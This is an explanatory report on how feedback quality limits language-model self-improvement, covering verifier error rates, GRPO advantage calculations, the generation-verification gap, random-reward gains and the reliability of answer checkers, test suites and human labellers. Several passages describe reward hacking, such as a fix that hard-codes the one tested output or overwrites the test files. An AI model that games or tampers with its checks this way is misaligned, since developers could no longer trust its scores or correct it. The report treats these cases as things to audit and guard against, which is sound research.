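# How feedback quality limits AI self-improvement, and how to audit the feedback

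## What is a learned feedback loop, and what should be asked of it?

In language model training, a feedback loop is a cycle in which a model produces outputs, a person or program scores them, and developers use the scores to train the model's next version. Developers usually start the loop after the model has first learned to predict human-written text. From then on, the model learns from its own attempts, and the scores determine which attempts it learns from.

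Self-improvement is the broader term for training or revision in which a system helps to produce its own data, tasks, scores or code. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) require only that the loop run without continuous human correction and that each round build on the last, so the system can still use teacher models, outside checkers and other helpers. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) define it as a system helping to produce a better version of itself or its outputs, with an evaluator determining what "better" means. Under that definition, a loop can run without faults and raise its score every round, yet produce a worse model if the evaluator is wrong about what counts as better.

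### One turn of the loop

Suppose a software team has a coding model and a stock of bug reports. The model proposes several fixes for each bug, and the team runs a test suite on each fix. The suite is a set of small programs that run the repaired code and compare the results with the expected ones. It accepts only fixes that pass every test. The team trains the next version of the model on the accepted fixes, then gives that version more bugs. The report uses this invented example throughout.

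The model in training is called the policy, written $\pi$. Given a bug report $x$, it assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible fix $y$. Sampling draws from this distribution, so four samples for one bug will usually be four different fixes. The test suite scores the fixes, and an update then changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring fixes more probable. The team then samples again from the updated policy.

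That last step separates a loop from ordinary training on a fixed dataset. If one style of fix passes a little more often in the first round, the second round contains more of it, so the suite has more chances to reward it. Drawing new samples from the current model also helps. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) compared training on accepted answers from the original model with training on accepted answers from the current one. They did about equally well early on, when the models were nearly the same, but training on the current model's answers did clearly better later. The same mechanism also amplifies mistakes in the scores, which return in greater numbers each round.

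### Where the scores come from

In human-preference training, people compare outputs and a second model learns to imitate their comparisons. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors as labellers. The labellers first wrote examples of good answers for OpenAI's GPT-3 to imitate, then ranked several model outputs for the same prompt. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, which scores outputs, to predict which output the labellers would prefer. In the last stage, the reward model alone scored the outputs of the model being trained, on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Labellers preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. Ouyang and colleagues note that their procedure aligns a model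 with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and themselves.

Training on AI judgements replaces some or all of those people with a judge, a language model prompted or trained to score outputs. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote roughly ten principles in plain language. A model criticised and revised its own answers using these principles, and the researchers fine-tuned a model on the revisions. They then sampled pairs of answers to harmful requests and gave a model a multiple-choice question about which answer better satisfied a principle. A reward model trained on those choices supplied the score for reinforcement learning. People still compared answers for helpfulness, but for harmlessness they provided only the principles and a few worked examples.

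Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program instead. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training language models, introduced the name and described the method as the older human-preference objective with the reward model replaced by a verification function. This function gives a fixed reward if the output checks out and zero otherwise. The roughly 30,000 prompts in *Tulu 3* were school and competition mathematics problems with known answers, plus instructions whose constraints a short program could check. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) lists unit tests for code as a standard source of such pass/fail rewards, so the bug-fixing loop also falls in this category. The scores take little compute to produce, and many researchers have assumed that they are hard to game. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies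 of scoring errors, reports that RLVR now underlies most open reasoning models.

A verifier, in what follows, is any mechanism that accepts or rejects an output, whether answer checker, test suite, proof checker or judge.

### From scores to an update

A score means little on its own. If every attempt at an easy bug passes, one more pass carries no information about which attempt to prefer. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, therefore compares each output with others for the same prompt. The policy produces a group of $G$ outputs with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and output $i$ receives the advantage

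$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The update makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and outputs with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage. A cap limits how much credit an output can get for a change in its probability within one update, and a penalty limits how far the model drifts from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage. Many variants have appeared since 2024, but the original formula is still used unchanged, for example in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026).

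Take four proposed fixes of which one passes, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25. The squared deviations are 0.5625 for the pass and 0.0625 for each failure; they average 0.1875, and the square root of that, the standard deviation, is about 0.433. The accepted fix gets $0.75/0.433 \approx 1.73$ and each rejected fix gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. (Software that divides by $G-1$ when it computes the standard deviation arrives at 1.5 and −0.5.)

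Mroueh gives the general form of the advantage for pass/fail rewards. If a share $p$ of the outputs passes, each pass has advantage $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each failure $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. Rare passes are therefore reinforced most strongly, and a single pass in 64 outputs has an advantage of about 7.9. This is sensible when the rare pass is a real solution to a hard problem, but a wrong output that the test suite passes by mistake is reinforced just as strongly.

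When all outputs in a group pass, or all fail, every numerator is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group, however many of the outputs were wrong. Since the formula uses only the reward, all accepted outputs in a group have the same advantage. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) raises this as a problem for diversity, because the objective doesn't favour several kinds of correct answer over one. The shared advantage also matters for feedback quality. If two of four fixes pass, one by repairing the bug and the other by returning the expected value for the only input the tests try, both have an advantage of exactly 1.

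The team in the example uses a simpler method than GRPO, called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains on accepted fixes with equal weight and discards the rest. *DeepSeekMath* reports better results for GRPO on two mathematics benchmarks, but its GRPO runs also took their scores from a learned reward model rather than directly from an answer check, so the comparison does not isolate the value of penalising failures. For judging feedback, the two methods differ mainly in how they treat a good fix that the suite wrongly rejects. Rejection sampling leaves it out of the training data, whereas GRPO makes the model less likely to produce it.

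Repeating the turn has a calculable result in an idealised case. Mroueh assumes that each round finds the exact best policy for its objective, without the cap on single updates. Leaving out a small stabilising constant, the pass rate $p_n$ after round $n$ then follows

$$p_n = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\exp\left(-\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})}}\right)},$$

where $p_0$ is the reference policy's pass rate and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty for drifting. With $p_0 = 0.25$ and $\beta = 1$, the pass rate rises to about 0.77 after one round and settles near 0.81. Mroueh proves that the resting point always lies above the start, and calls this amplification of success. But "success" in the proof is whatever earns a reward of 1. As Gupta and Joshi point out, the result holds for any pass/fail reward, so GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, its errors included.

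### Intended reward and proxy reward

The intended reward $r^*$ is the score an output would get if someone judged it exactly as the designers meant. The proxy reward $r$ is the score the training process assigns. A false positive is a wrong output that the verifier accepts ($r = 1$ although $r^* = 0$), and a false negative is a right output that it rejects. A checker that compares strings will produce a false negative if the output is "0.5" and the answer key has "1/2". A test suite that never runs the broken part of a program will produce false positives.

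The corresponding rates are $\rho^+ = P(r=1 \mid r^*=0)$ and $\rho^- = P(r=0 \mid r^*=1)$. Low rates can still leave poor training data. Say that 40 of 100 proposed fixes are right and that the suite errs 10% of the time in each direction. It accepts 36 right fixes and 6 wrong ones, so one accepted fix in seven is wrong. On harder bugs, where only 10 of 100 fixes are right, the same suite accepts 9 right fixes and 9 wrong ones. Half the training data is now bad, though the suite is no worse than before. (Youden's index, $J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$, is 0.8 in both cases; its bearing on training comes later.)

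Feedback with the same error rate can also contain different kinds of error. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) separates random errors from systematic ones. The chance of a random error may depend on whether the output is correct, but not on anything else about the task or output. Systematic errors do depend on some other property of the task or output. For example, a test makes random errors if a network delay causes it to fail one time in twenty. A test that accepts any program containing a certain word makes systematic errors, which are exploitable if the policy can learn to write that word.

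These quantities are undefined until the designers choose $r^*$, and that choice affects what counts as an error. Gupta and Joshi give the example of a correct answer reached through faulty steps. Accepting it is a false positive if the designers wanted valid reasoning, but not if they wanted only the correct answer. The software team likewise has to decide whether a patch that fixes the bug but opens a security hole counts as correct.

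An oracle reward is a trusted measurement of the intended reward, used to check the proxy. Egashira and colleagues could have one at every training step because they chose sums of decimal numbers as their task, where the correct answer is easy to compute, and planted the verifier's errors themselves. The software team could ask experienced engineers to review a random sample of accepted and rejected fixes, though this is slow and the engineers can make mistakes. Without such a measurement, the team can't tell whether a rising pass rate comes from better fixes or from reward hacking, which means raising the proxy reward in a way that does not serve the intended one.

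### The four questions

An audit of a training signal puts four questions to it. For the bug-fixing loop they come out as follows.

- Source: who wrote the tests, from what knowledge of the program, and did the coding model have a hand in them?
- Coverage: of all the ways in which a fix can be wrong, and all the things it ought to do, what share would make any difference to the suite's verdict?
- Corruption: how often does the suite return a wrong verdict by chance, and can a proposed fix change the tests or the recorded result?
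- Incentives: is repairing the bug the easiest way for the policy to pass, and if not, what is?

Tampering means changing the process that produces or records the score, rather than the output that the process scores. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Locking the test files prevents one form of tampering but doesn't make up for a missing test, and adding even a hundred tests won't stop a fix from overwriting them.

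Gupta and Joshi locate verifier errors at four points in the loop: the reference answers, the extraction of an answer from the output, the checker itself, and any access that lets the policy alter the checker or its surroundings. An engineer can inspect each of these. Inspection alone can't answer the question about incentives, because how the policy will respond to an error depends on the policy as much as on the tests. Two teams with the same leaky test suite and different models may get different results.

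### Fixed and changing evaluators

So far the test suite has stayed the same while the model changed. Chen and colleagues call improvement against a fixed evaluator outside the system bounded self-refinement. They contrast it with open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which the system also modifies the criteria or machinery of improvement, leaving nothing fixed outside it. The bug-fixing loop would move towards open-ended self-improvement if the coding model also wrote the tests for the next round. Nearly all the work in their survey is bounded, with an automatic score and people who audit the outcomes.

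Many loops fall between the two. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can collect new human comparisons on the latest policy and train a new reward model from them, so the evaluator changes but still depends on human judgment. *DeepSeekMath* reports a variant that keeps retraining the reward model on the policy's recent outputs, mixed with 10% of older data, because an old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise the updated policy. The labels used to train that reward model came from checking answers by rule, so the loop still relied on an answer key from outside it. Whether the evaluator changes matters less than whether something the policy does not influence controls the change.

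With a fixed evaluator, learning stops once the policy passes every test on every bug, even if the fixes still have faults. All the rewards in each group are then equal, so the advantages are zero. New tests restart learning, but a pass rate of 80% on the new tests is not comparable with 80% on the old ones. If the model wrote the new tests, the pass rate may rise only because they are easier. To find out, the team would need an oracle reward on bugs kept out of the loop.

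## In what sense does feedback limit self-improvement?

The usual claim is that a model trained on feedback can become no better than that feedback. This is too vague to test, because "better" could refer to a benchmark score, the range of problems the model can solve or the knowledge stored in it. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a measurable version of the claim.

### The generation-verification gap

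Write $Q(\pi)$ for the average intended reward of a policy's outputs. A verifier $v$ scores the outputs, and the scores change how much weight each one carries:

$$\pi_v(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\, w\big(r_v(x,y)\big).$$

Here $r_v$ is the verifier's score and $w$ turns it into a weight. In plain filtering, an accepted output has weight 1 and a rejected one weight 0, so $\pi_v$ is the policy's output with the rejects taken out. The generation-verification gap is the improvement that this selection makes:

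$$\operatorname{gap}(\pi, v) = Q(\pi_v) - Q(\pi).$$

In the bug-fixing loop, the gap is the percentage of accepted fixes that are correct minus the percentage of all proposed fixes that are correct. In the earlier example, filtering raised the percentage from 40% to 86%, so the gap is about 46 points. Song and colleagues focus on the case where one model both writes and grades the outputs.

Training on the accepted outputs then gives a new policy $\pi'$. Adding and subtracting the same term splits the gain from one round into two parts:

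$$Q(\pi') - Q(\pi) = \underbrace{Q(\pi_v) - Q(\pi)}_{\text{gap}} + \underbrace{Q(\pi') - Q(\pi_v)}_{\text{update error}}.$$

The update error is the difference in quality between the new policy and the filtered outputs it was meant to imitate. Song and colleagues note that this error is often small. When it is, a round of training improves the policy by about as much as the verifier's selection improves the sample. Selection can improve the sample only if the policy's outputs vary in quality.

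To measure the gap, Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question, had the same model grade every answer once, dropped the answers with low grades and compared accuracy before and after. This involves no training, so the update error can't affect the measurement. They used base models, which have only learned to predict text, from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models gave a probability that the answer was correct, wrote a short justification followed by a verdict or a score out of ten, or compared answers in pairs in a knock-out tournament. The main tests were GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and the harder MATH benchmark.

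The gaps were modest on GSM8K, where no single grading method raised any model's accuracy by as much as 8 points, and they had no clear relation to model size. But a strong model has fewer errors left to remove, and those are harder to spot, so Song and colleagues also divide each question's gap by the distance to a perfect score. This relative gap tends to grow with the amount of computation used in pretraining, at least when the model grades by writing a justification and a score. In the Qwen-1.5 family it rises from roughly zero at 0.5 billion parameters to 15% at 72 billion, although the 7-billion model falls below the 4-billion one. The trend disappeared in two of the three chat-tuned families they tried.

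They also conclude that small models can't improve themselves, naming three whose gap is zero or negative under nearly all grading methods. Their table supports this only for Qwen-1.5 0.5B. Qwen-2 0.5B gained up to 4.6 points and Llama-2 7B up to 2.3, so the evidence for a minimum size is weaker than they claim. The results were clearer when they paired different models. A stronger verifier widened the gap and a stronger generator narrowed it. A team that keeps the same verifier while its policy improves should therefore expect smaller gains from each round.

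The type of task mattered as well. On trivia questions, Qwen-2 72B answered 41% correctly, and grading its own answers raised its score by less than one point. Song and colleagues suggest that a model that lacks a fact can neither state it nor recognise it. On 4×4 sudoku puzzles, filtering raised Qwen-2 72B from 9% to about 26%, but Qwen-2 7B and most of the other models gained nothing, even though checking a finished grid is far easier than filling in an empty one. A task being easy to verify in principle therefore helps only if the verifier being used can do the checking.

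All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the sizes of the gaps are now of historical interest, but the definition and the split into two parts apply to any model.

### Repeated filtering

Suppose 20% of the coding model's fixes are right, and the test suite accepts 90% of right fixes and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 fixes, it accepts 18 right ones and 8 wrong ones, so 69% of the accepted fixes are right. If 69% of the next model's fixes are right and the suite's error rates stay the same, 95% of the fixes accepted in the next round will be right.

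The calculation is simplest in odds, the number of right fixes for each wrong one. Filtering multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two acceptance rates. With $o_n$ for the odds after round $n$,

$$o_n = o_0 \left(\frac{1-\rho^-}{\rho^+}\right)^n.$$

Here the ratio is $0.9/0.1 = 9$, and the odds go from 0.25 to 2.25 to 20.25. A verifier that accepts right and wrong fixes equally often has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged, however many rounds the team runs.

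The ratio can separate verifiers that Youden's index treats as equal. A stricter suite that accepts 81% of right fixes and 1% of wrong ones has an index of 0.8, just like the suite above, but its ratio is 81. It reaches 95% in a single round, though the team has to sample more fixes to collect the same number of accepted ones. (In GRPO, where rejected outputs also affect the update, the theory of noisy rewards gives the index a larger role.)

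This assumes that the suite's errors fall on different fixes each time. Suppose instead that the errors are systematic, so that one kind of wrong fix, making up 10% of the wrong ones, always passes and one kind of right fix always fails. The first round still gives a 69% share of right fixes. But every fix left after that round, right or wrong, is of a kind that always passes, so later rounds leave the share at 69%. An engineer who measured the suite again on these remaining fixes would find that its false positive rate had risen from 10% to 100%, although nobody had changed the tests. If the suite instead rejected one right fix in ten at random, while still always passing the same kind of wrong fix, the share would fall to 67% in the second round and 65% in the third.

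Song and colleagues ran self-improvement loops in which four Qwen-1.5 models verified their own answers. On GSM8K, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar speed for the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter models. On MATH, it took about four rounds. They also tracked pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. Over the rounds, pass@k rose for small $k$ and fell for large $k$, which means that a typical answer got better but the models stopped solving some questions they had occasionally solved before.

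A further experiment points to the verifier as the cause. When Song and colleagues filtered the 7-billion-parameter model's answers with the true labels, pass@k no longer fell for large $k$. When they used the 72-billion-parameter model as the verifier, pass@k fell again. They attribute this to a better but imperfect verifier still accepting some wrong answers, which the policy then concentrates on for some questions. The calculation gives the same result for systematic errors.

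### What the policy never samples

Feedback can't pick out a correct answer if the model never samples one, because multiplying odds of zero by any ratio leaves zero. If none of the sampled fixes for a bug is right, even a perfect test suite can only reject them all, and the team has nothing to train on. GRPO also gets no training signal from a group of samples that are all wrong.

A language model gives almost every string a nonzero probability, so in practice the limit depends on how often it samples a correct answer. If a correct answer has probability 1 in 1,000, a group of 64 samples contains it about 6% of the time, and a team that keeps sampling will eventually find and reinforce it. If the probability is 1 in a million, about one group in 16,000 contains it.

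In theory, a model could get around this. The same parameters produce its answers to all prompts, so training on easy bugs could make the right fix for a hard bug more probable, even if that fix was never sampled. Song and colleagues allow for this possibility but didn't observe it. In their self-improvement loops, the 7-billion- and 14-billion-parameter models gained more in the first round than the gap accounted for, but the extra gain came from writing answers in the format that the grading script required.

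The limit also applies only to feedback given as scores. An engineer who writes the correct fix adds an output that the policy might never have produced. The labellers in Ouyang et al. did the same when they wrote example answers before ranking any.

### Sharpening: the model as its own verifier

When a model grades itself, it receives no outside information about the task. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that self-grading can still improve the model by saving computation. A model may give a good answer more probability than any other single answer and still seldom produce it, because thousands of worse answers share the remaining probability. Computing the probability of a given answer is easy, but finding the most probable answer is intractable in the worst case.

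Huang and colleagues call training "sharpening" when it moves probability towards outputs with a high self-reward, a score computed from the original model alone. Their theory uses the simplest such score, $\log \pi_0(y \mid x)$, which is the log-probability that the original model $\pi_0$ gives to output $y$ for prompt $x$. For nearly all prompts, a sharpened model puts nearly all its probability on $y^*(x)$, the output that $\pi_0$ makes most probable.

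The fine-tuning variant samples $N$ outputs for each prompt, keeps the one with the highest probability and trains on it. For this to work, $y^*(x)$ has to turn up among the samples, and the cost depends on

$$C = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right].$$

If the most probable fix has probability 1 in 1,000 for every bug, then $C = 1000$. Huang and colleagues call $C$ the coverage coefficient. Coverage here means how much probability the model gives its own best output, while in the audit questions it means what the feedback can register. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples from the original model and reads off probabilities needs a number of samples proportional to $C$, and that the fine-tuning variant comes close to this minimum. The proof also assumes that the model in training can represent the distribution of the selected outputs.

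The reinforcement-learning variant maximises the same self-reward minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for drifting from the original model. The ideal solution raises each of the original model's probabilities to the power $1 + 1/\beta$ and rescales them to sum to 1. With $\beta = 0.25$ the power is 5, so three answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 end up at about 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01. But if the top two answers instead start at 0.41 and 0.40, the first ends up only 1.13 times as probable as the second. The guarantee for this variant therefore requires a margin between the most probable output and every other, as well as a stronger form of the condition on $C$. The fine-tuning variant needs no margin, because it picks the most probable answer whenever that answer appears in the sample.

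Reinforcement learning can also explore by adding a bonus for outputs unlike those already tried. Huang and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed then no longer depends on $C$. Instead, the model must be structured so that what it learns from some outputs carries over to others. The margin is still necessary. They also construct cases, for one simple class of models, where exploration needs exponentially fewer samples than fine-tuning.

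These theorems concern the original model's most probable answer, not the correct one, so sharpening helps only as far as the most probable answer tends to be right. Huang and colleagues tested this by drawing up to 50 answers and keeping the most probable. This method beat drawing a single answer at random for every combination of model and task, but it did not always beat greedy decoding, which picks the most likely next word at each step. Accuracy sometimes fell as the number of samples grew, either because the model was weak at the task or because selecting by probability favoured short answers, which tend to be more probable but leave no room for working. Training on the selected answers raised Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy over its greedy baseline by a relative 19% on MATH and 2% on GSM8K. These estimates are favourable because the researchers trained only on promising combinations and reported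 the best checkpoint of each run.

Outside feedback may work in a similar way. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards improves behaviour by changing the distribution of final outputs, without reshaping the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors. An answer key provides a way to choose the right answer when it isn't the most probable one. Without such a check, a self-improvement loop can converge on the model's confident mistakes.

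### Gains from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that a model can improve even when its reward carries no information, which should not happen if selection by the verifier determines the gain. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO for 300 steps, changing only the reward rule between runs, and tested it on MATH-500, a benchmark of competition problems.

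| Outputs that received the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| Those with the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Those matching the untrained model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| Those matching a label known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A random half | 21.4 |
| Those with something in the required answer box | 13.8 |

A coin flip favours right and wrong outputs equally, so its gap is zero on average. In the split given earlier, all 21.4 points therefore fall under update error, which was supposed to be small. Researchers disagree about where those points come from.

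Shao and colleagues point to the model's existing habit of writing Python code as part of its reasoning, although it could not run the code. Before this training, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and answers without it 28.0%. During training with random and other uninformative rewards, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90%. This can only be part of the explanation. If accuracy within each group had stayed the same, a rise from 65% to 90% would have added about 8 percentage points to overall accuracy, and a rise to 100% would have added 11.5.

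In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues use clipping, the cap that GRPO places on changes within one update, to explain why random rewards would strengthen a model's existing habits. The original version had left the mechanism open. Once a token (a word or piece of a word) has gained more than a set fraction of its old probability, say 20%, GRPO ignores further positive advantages for it but still applies negative ones, which push it back down. Once the token has lost more than 20%, GRPO ignores negative advantages and applies positive ones, which push it back up. A token with probability 0.85 can't gain 20%, since that would take it above 1, so only the upward correction can apply to it. By their account, tokens that were already probable therefore become more so over many random updates.

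*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) agrees that clipping under random rewards makes outputs more confident, but finds that added confidence alone doesn't improve accuracy. It attributes the gains to the model's strength. A random reward does harm when it rewards a wrong answer or penalises a right one, and a model that is usually right produces fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance.

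Another possible explanation is contamination, where the model saw the test problems, or close copies, in pretraining. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random and wrong rewards push Qwen2.5 from reasoning towards retrieving stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* notes that Qwen's developers have acknowledged possible contamination from the similarity between MATH's training and validation problems. Shao and colleagues' results on the AIME 2025 competition, whose problems postdate the training data of every model in the study, also fit this explanation. On those problems, the substitutes for true rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and true rewards had a clear advantage.

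Contamination can't fully explain the gains from random rewards, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, obtained them on newly generated arithmetic problems. They also tested whether model strength explains the gains. They used two saved versions of the open model OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of its general pretraining and one from slightly later, after its developers had begun adding more task-focused data. They trained both versions on identical stored outputs with identical random rewards, so the same wrong answers were rewarded in each. Over 16 runs, the later version gained 4.5 points on average from the earlier version's outputs and 13.7 from its own. The earlier version gained 0.6 and 2.9. The difference must therefore come from the model being trained rather than the strength of the outputs.

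In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the problems with random tokens. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. They conclude that the prompt elicits behaviour the model already has, and that chance reinforcement sometimes makes this behaviour more usable.

The average gains of 4.5 and 13.7 points are a fairer measure of what random rewards do than the best run of the later OLMo-2 version, which rose from 13.5% to 80%. Picking out the best run requires a test with known answers, so the selection uses information about correctness that random rewards don't provide.

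Models' scores before training are also disputed. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found discrepancies between the scores reported in several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and official or standardised results. They argue that a claimed gain in reasoning should at least beat what a few worked examples in the prompt achieve without training. Shao and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, since they found that even an irrelevant prompt could sometimes raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's initial score.

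The gains mostly don't carry over to other model families. Shao and colleagues tested the same rewards on eight more models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models still benefited from most of the rewards, but the Llama and OLMo models almost always stayed flat or got worse under random and wrong rewards, and the two OLMo models made significant gains only with true answers. However, *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle, and the OLMo-2 results of Mao and colleagues are another exception.

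The objection is right that scores can rise without informative feedback, but it doesn't show that a loop can learn which answers are right from a reward that carries no such information. Mao and colleagues prove that a random reward carries none. When scores rise anyway, the model already had the ability from pretraining, and the team can't choose which of the model's habits the random reward will strengthen. Qwen2.5-Math-7B happened to have a habit that suited the test.

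### Good feedback that goes unused

Results can also understate the quality of feedback, because a model may not make full use of it. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models under close to ideal conditions for revising their answers. When a model got a problem wrong, a second model with access to the correct answer wrote feedback on the mistake, and the first model tried again. The problems covered mathematics, science and general knowledge, and the models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest available in early 2025. Accuracy rose over repeated attempts but levelled off below what the models would have reached by using the feedback fully. Sampling more varied answers and banning repeats of earlier wrong ones helped, but accuracy still fell short of that level. The researchers investigated overconfidence and the models' familiarity with the material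 as possible causes, but neither explained the shortfall.

That experiment changed the prompt, not the model's parameters, but Mao and colleagues report a similar failure in training. They trained two versions of OLMo-2, each with 3.5% accuracy on synthetic arithmetic problems, using the same true rewards. In their best runs, one reached 8.5% and the other 55%. Because both started with equal accuracy, a shortage of right answers to reinforce doesn't obviously explain the difference. Versions from early in pretraining hardly improved, even though every reward was correct.

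These results are compatible with feedback as an upper limit, because a loop can fall short of its limit. When a loop stalls, a team may try to improve the tests even though the problem is in the learner. The team can check this with the split into gap and update error if it has an oracle reward for a sample of outputs. If the accepted fixes are much better than the policy's average but the newly trained model isn't, the tests are selecting better fixes and the improvement is being lost in the update.

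### The version that survives

Feedback limits only the part of an improvement that it causes. The verifier's scores affect only outputs that the policy samples, and they favour right outputs over wrong ones only as far as the verifier can tell them apart among the policy's current outputs. Once the policy has concentrated on errors that the verifier accepts, more rounds with the same verifier can't remove them. Other changes in the score come from what the model already had before training, and they can raise or lower it.

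A developer can estimate how much of a gain comes from the feedback by training a second copy of the model with rewards assigned by coin flip, as a control. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training with true answers raised the MATH-500 score by 29.1 points and the control raised it by 21.4, so the answer key accounted for about 8 points. Without the control, a developer would probably have credited the answer key with all 29. One control run isn't enough, though, because Mao and colleagues' random-reward runs differed widely from one another.

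## Who or what produces the feedback?

Sources of feedback differ in cost and in how much information they have about which outputs are right. People who supply scores also differ in what they want. The table compares eight sources outside the model being trained.

| Source | What it can know | Cost | Whose aims it reflects | Which way it tends to err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid labellers | What a reader notices in the time allowed | Wages for every label | The employer's instructions, the labellers' own taste and their pay | Accepts fluent but wrong outputs |
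| Experts | Faults that take training to see | High fees, few people | The standards of their profession | Either way |
| Users | Whether the output solved their own problem | Cheap to collect, laborious to clean | Their own | Accepts, if silence counts as approval |
| AI judges | What the judge model has learned, plus any principles, rubric or answer key in its prompt | One model call or more per output | The authors of the principles and the judge's developer | Mostly accepts |
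| Answer checkers | One reference answer | Almost nothing per output | The author of the answer key | Mostly rejects |
| Test suites | The program's behaviour on the inputs tried | Engineers' time to write, little to run | The authors of the tests | Mostly accepts |
| Proof checkers | Whether a proof establishes a formal statement | Skilled work to state the problem, little to run | The author of the formal statement | Rarely wrong about the proof; either way about the problem it stands for |
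| Outcomes in the world | What happened after someone used the output | Slow, sometimes expensive | Whoever chose which outcome to record | Either way, through luck and outside causes |

Measurements support the last column for judges and programs. For people and outcomes, it gives what one would expect from how each source works.

### People and outcomes

Suppose the software team pays contractors to compare pairs of fixes. If it pays per label, contractors earn more by deciding quickly, and approving a tidy fix with a confident explanation is quicker than checking it. If it pays contractors for agreeing with each other, a contractor is safest giving the verdict the others will probably give, even after spotting a fault they will miss.

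The other constraint is what the annotators know. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), annotators checked 110 revised answers to hard technical prompts and set 16 aside as outside their expertise. Contractors required to judge every answer would have guessed on some of these. Experts could judge more of them, but each label would cost more.

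Reference labels contain mistakes too. Gupta and Joshi cite estimates that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, are wrong, as are about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of human verdicts on steps in mathematical reasoning. A team that measures its verifier against such labels will count some of the labellers' mistakes as the verifier's.

Users aren't paid for their feedback and know whether an answer helped them, but they judge it by their own needs. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should have been vegan. That complaint helps in serving this person but is misleading as a general lesson about pasta recipes. A model used to sort complaints from real conversations classified only 47.9% as ones that should apply to everyone asking the same question. Users also can't complain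 about errors they don't notice, so a team that treats silence as approval will reward convincing mistakes.

Outcomes can reveal faults that nobody looked for. The team could wait to see whether customers report the same bug again, but that might take weeks, and a bad fix to code that nobody runs would appear to work because nobody would report the bug. Chen and colleagues describe verification in robotics, where loops depend on physical outcomes, as expensive, noisy and slow.

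### Answer checkers

*TinyV* (Xu, Li et al., 2025) measured how often a widely used rule-based checker rejects correct mathematics answers. A 7-billion-parameter model answered more than 250,000 problems four times each, and the checker rejected about 226,000 answers that were in the required format. Two language models then compared the rejected answers with the answer key, and both judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) correct. The researchers checked 200 of those by hand and found one mistake. The most common causes of these wrong rejections were ordinary words in the answer or the key, formatting such as missing spaces, and differences in notation, such as an interval written as an inequality.

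The 38% is a share of the checker's rejections, although the abstract of *TinyV* presents it as a share of the model's responses. The false negative rate $\rho^-$ must be lower, because its denominator also includes the right answers that the checker accepted. For example, if the checker accepted 700,000 right answers, $\rho^-$ would be 87,000 out of 787,000, or 11%. That would fit Gupta and Joshi's results for rule-based checkers in mathematics, which on average accept 86% to 93% of right answers and so reject 7% to 14%. At least 99% of the answers these checkers accept are right. On general science questions, they accept only 35% to 58% of right answers.

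The rate also depends on settings that a team may never look at. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) tested four checker configurations, two of which used the same software library with different rules for extracting the answer. It reported that the four accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten reference answers that were mathematically identical to the originals, and that the two configurations sharing a library disagreed on 49.9% of them. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes one way this happens. The checker could change the expression when it read a reference answer directly, so the developers had to wrap the answer in the markup for a final answer first.

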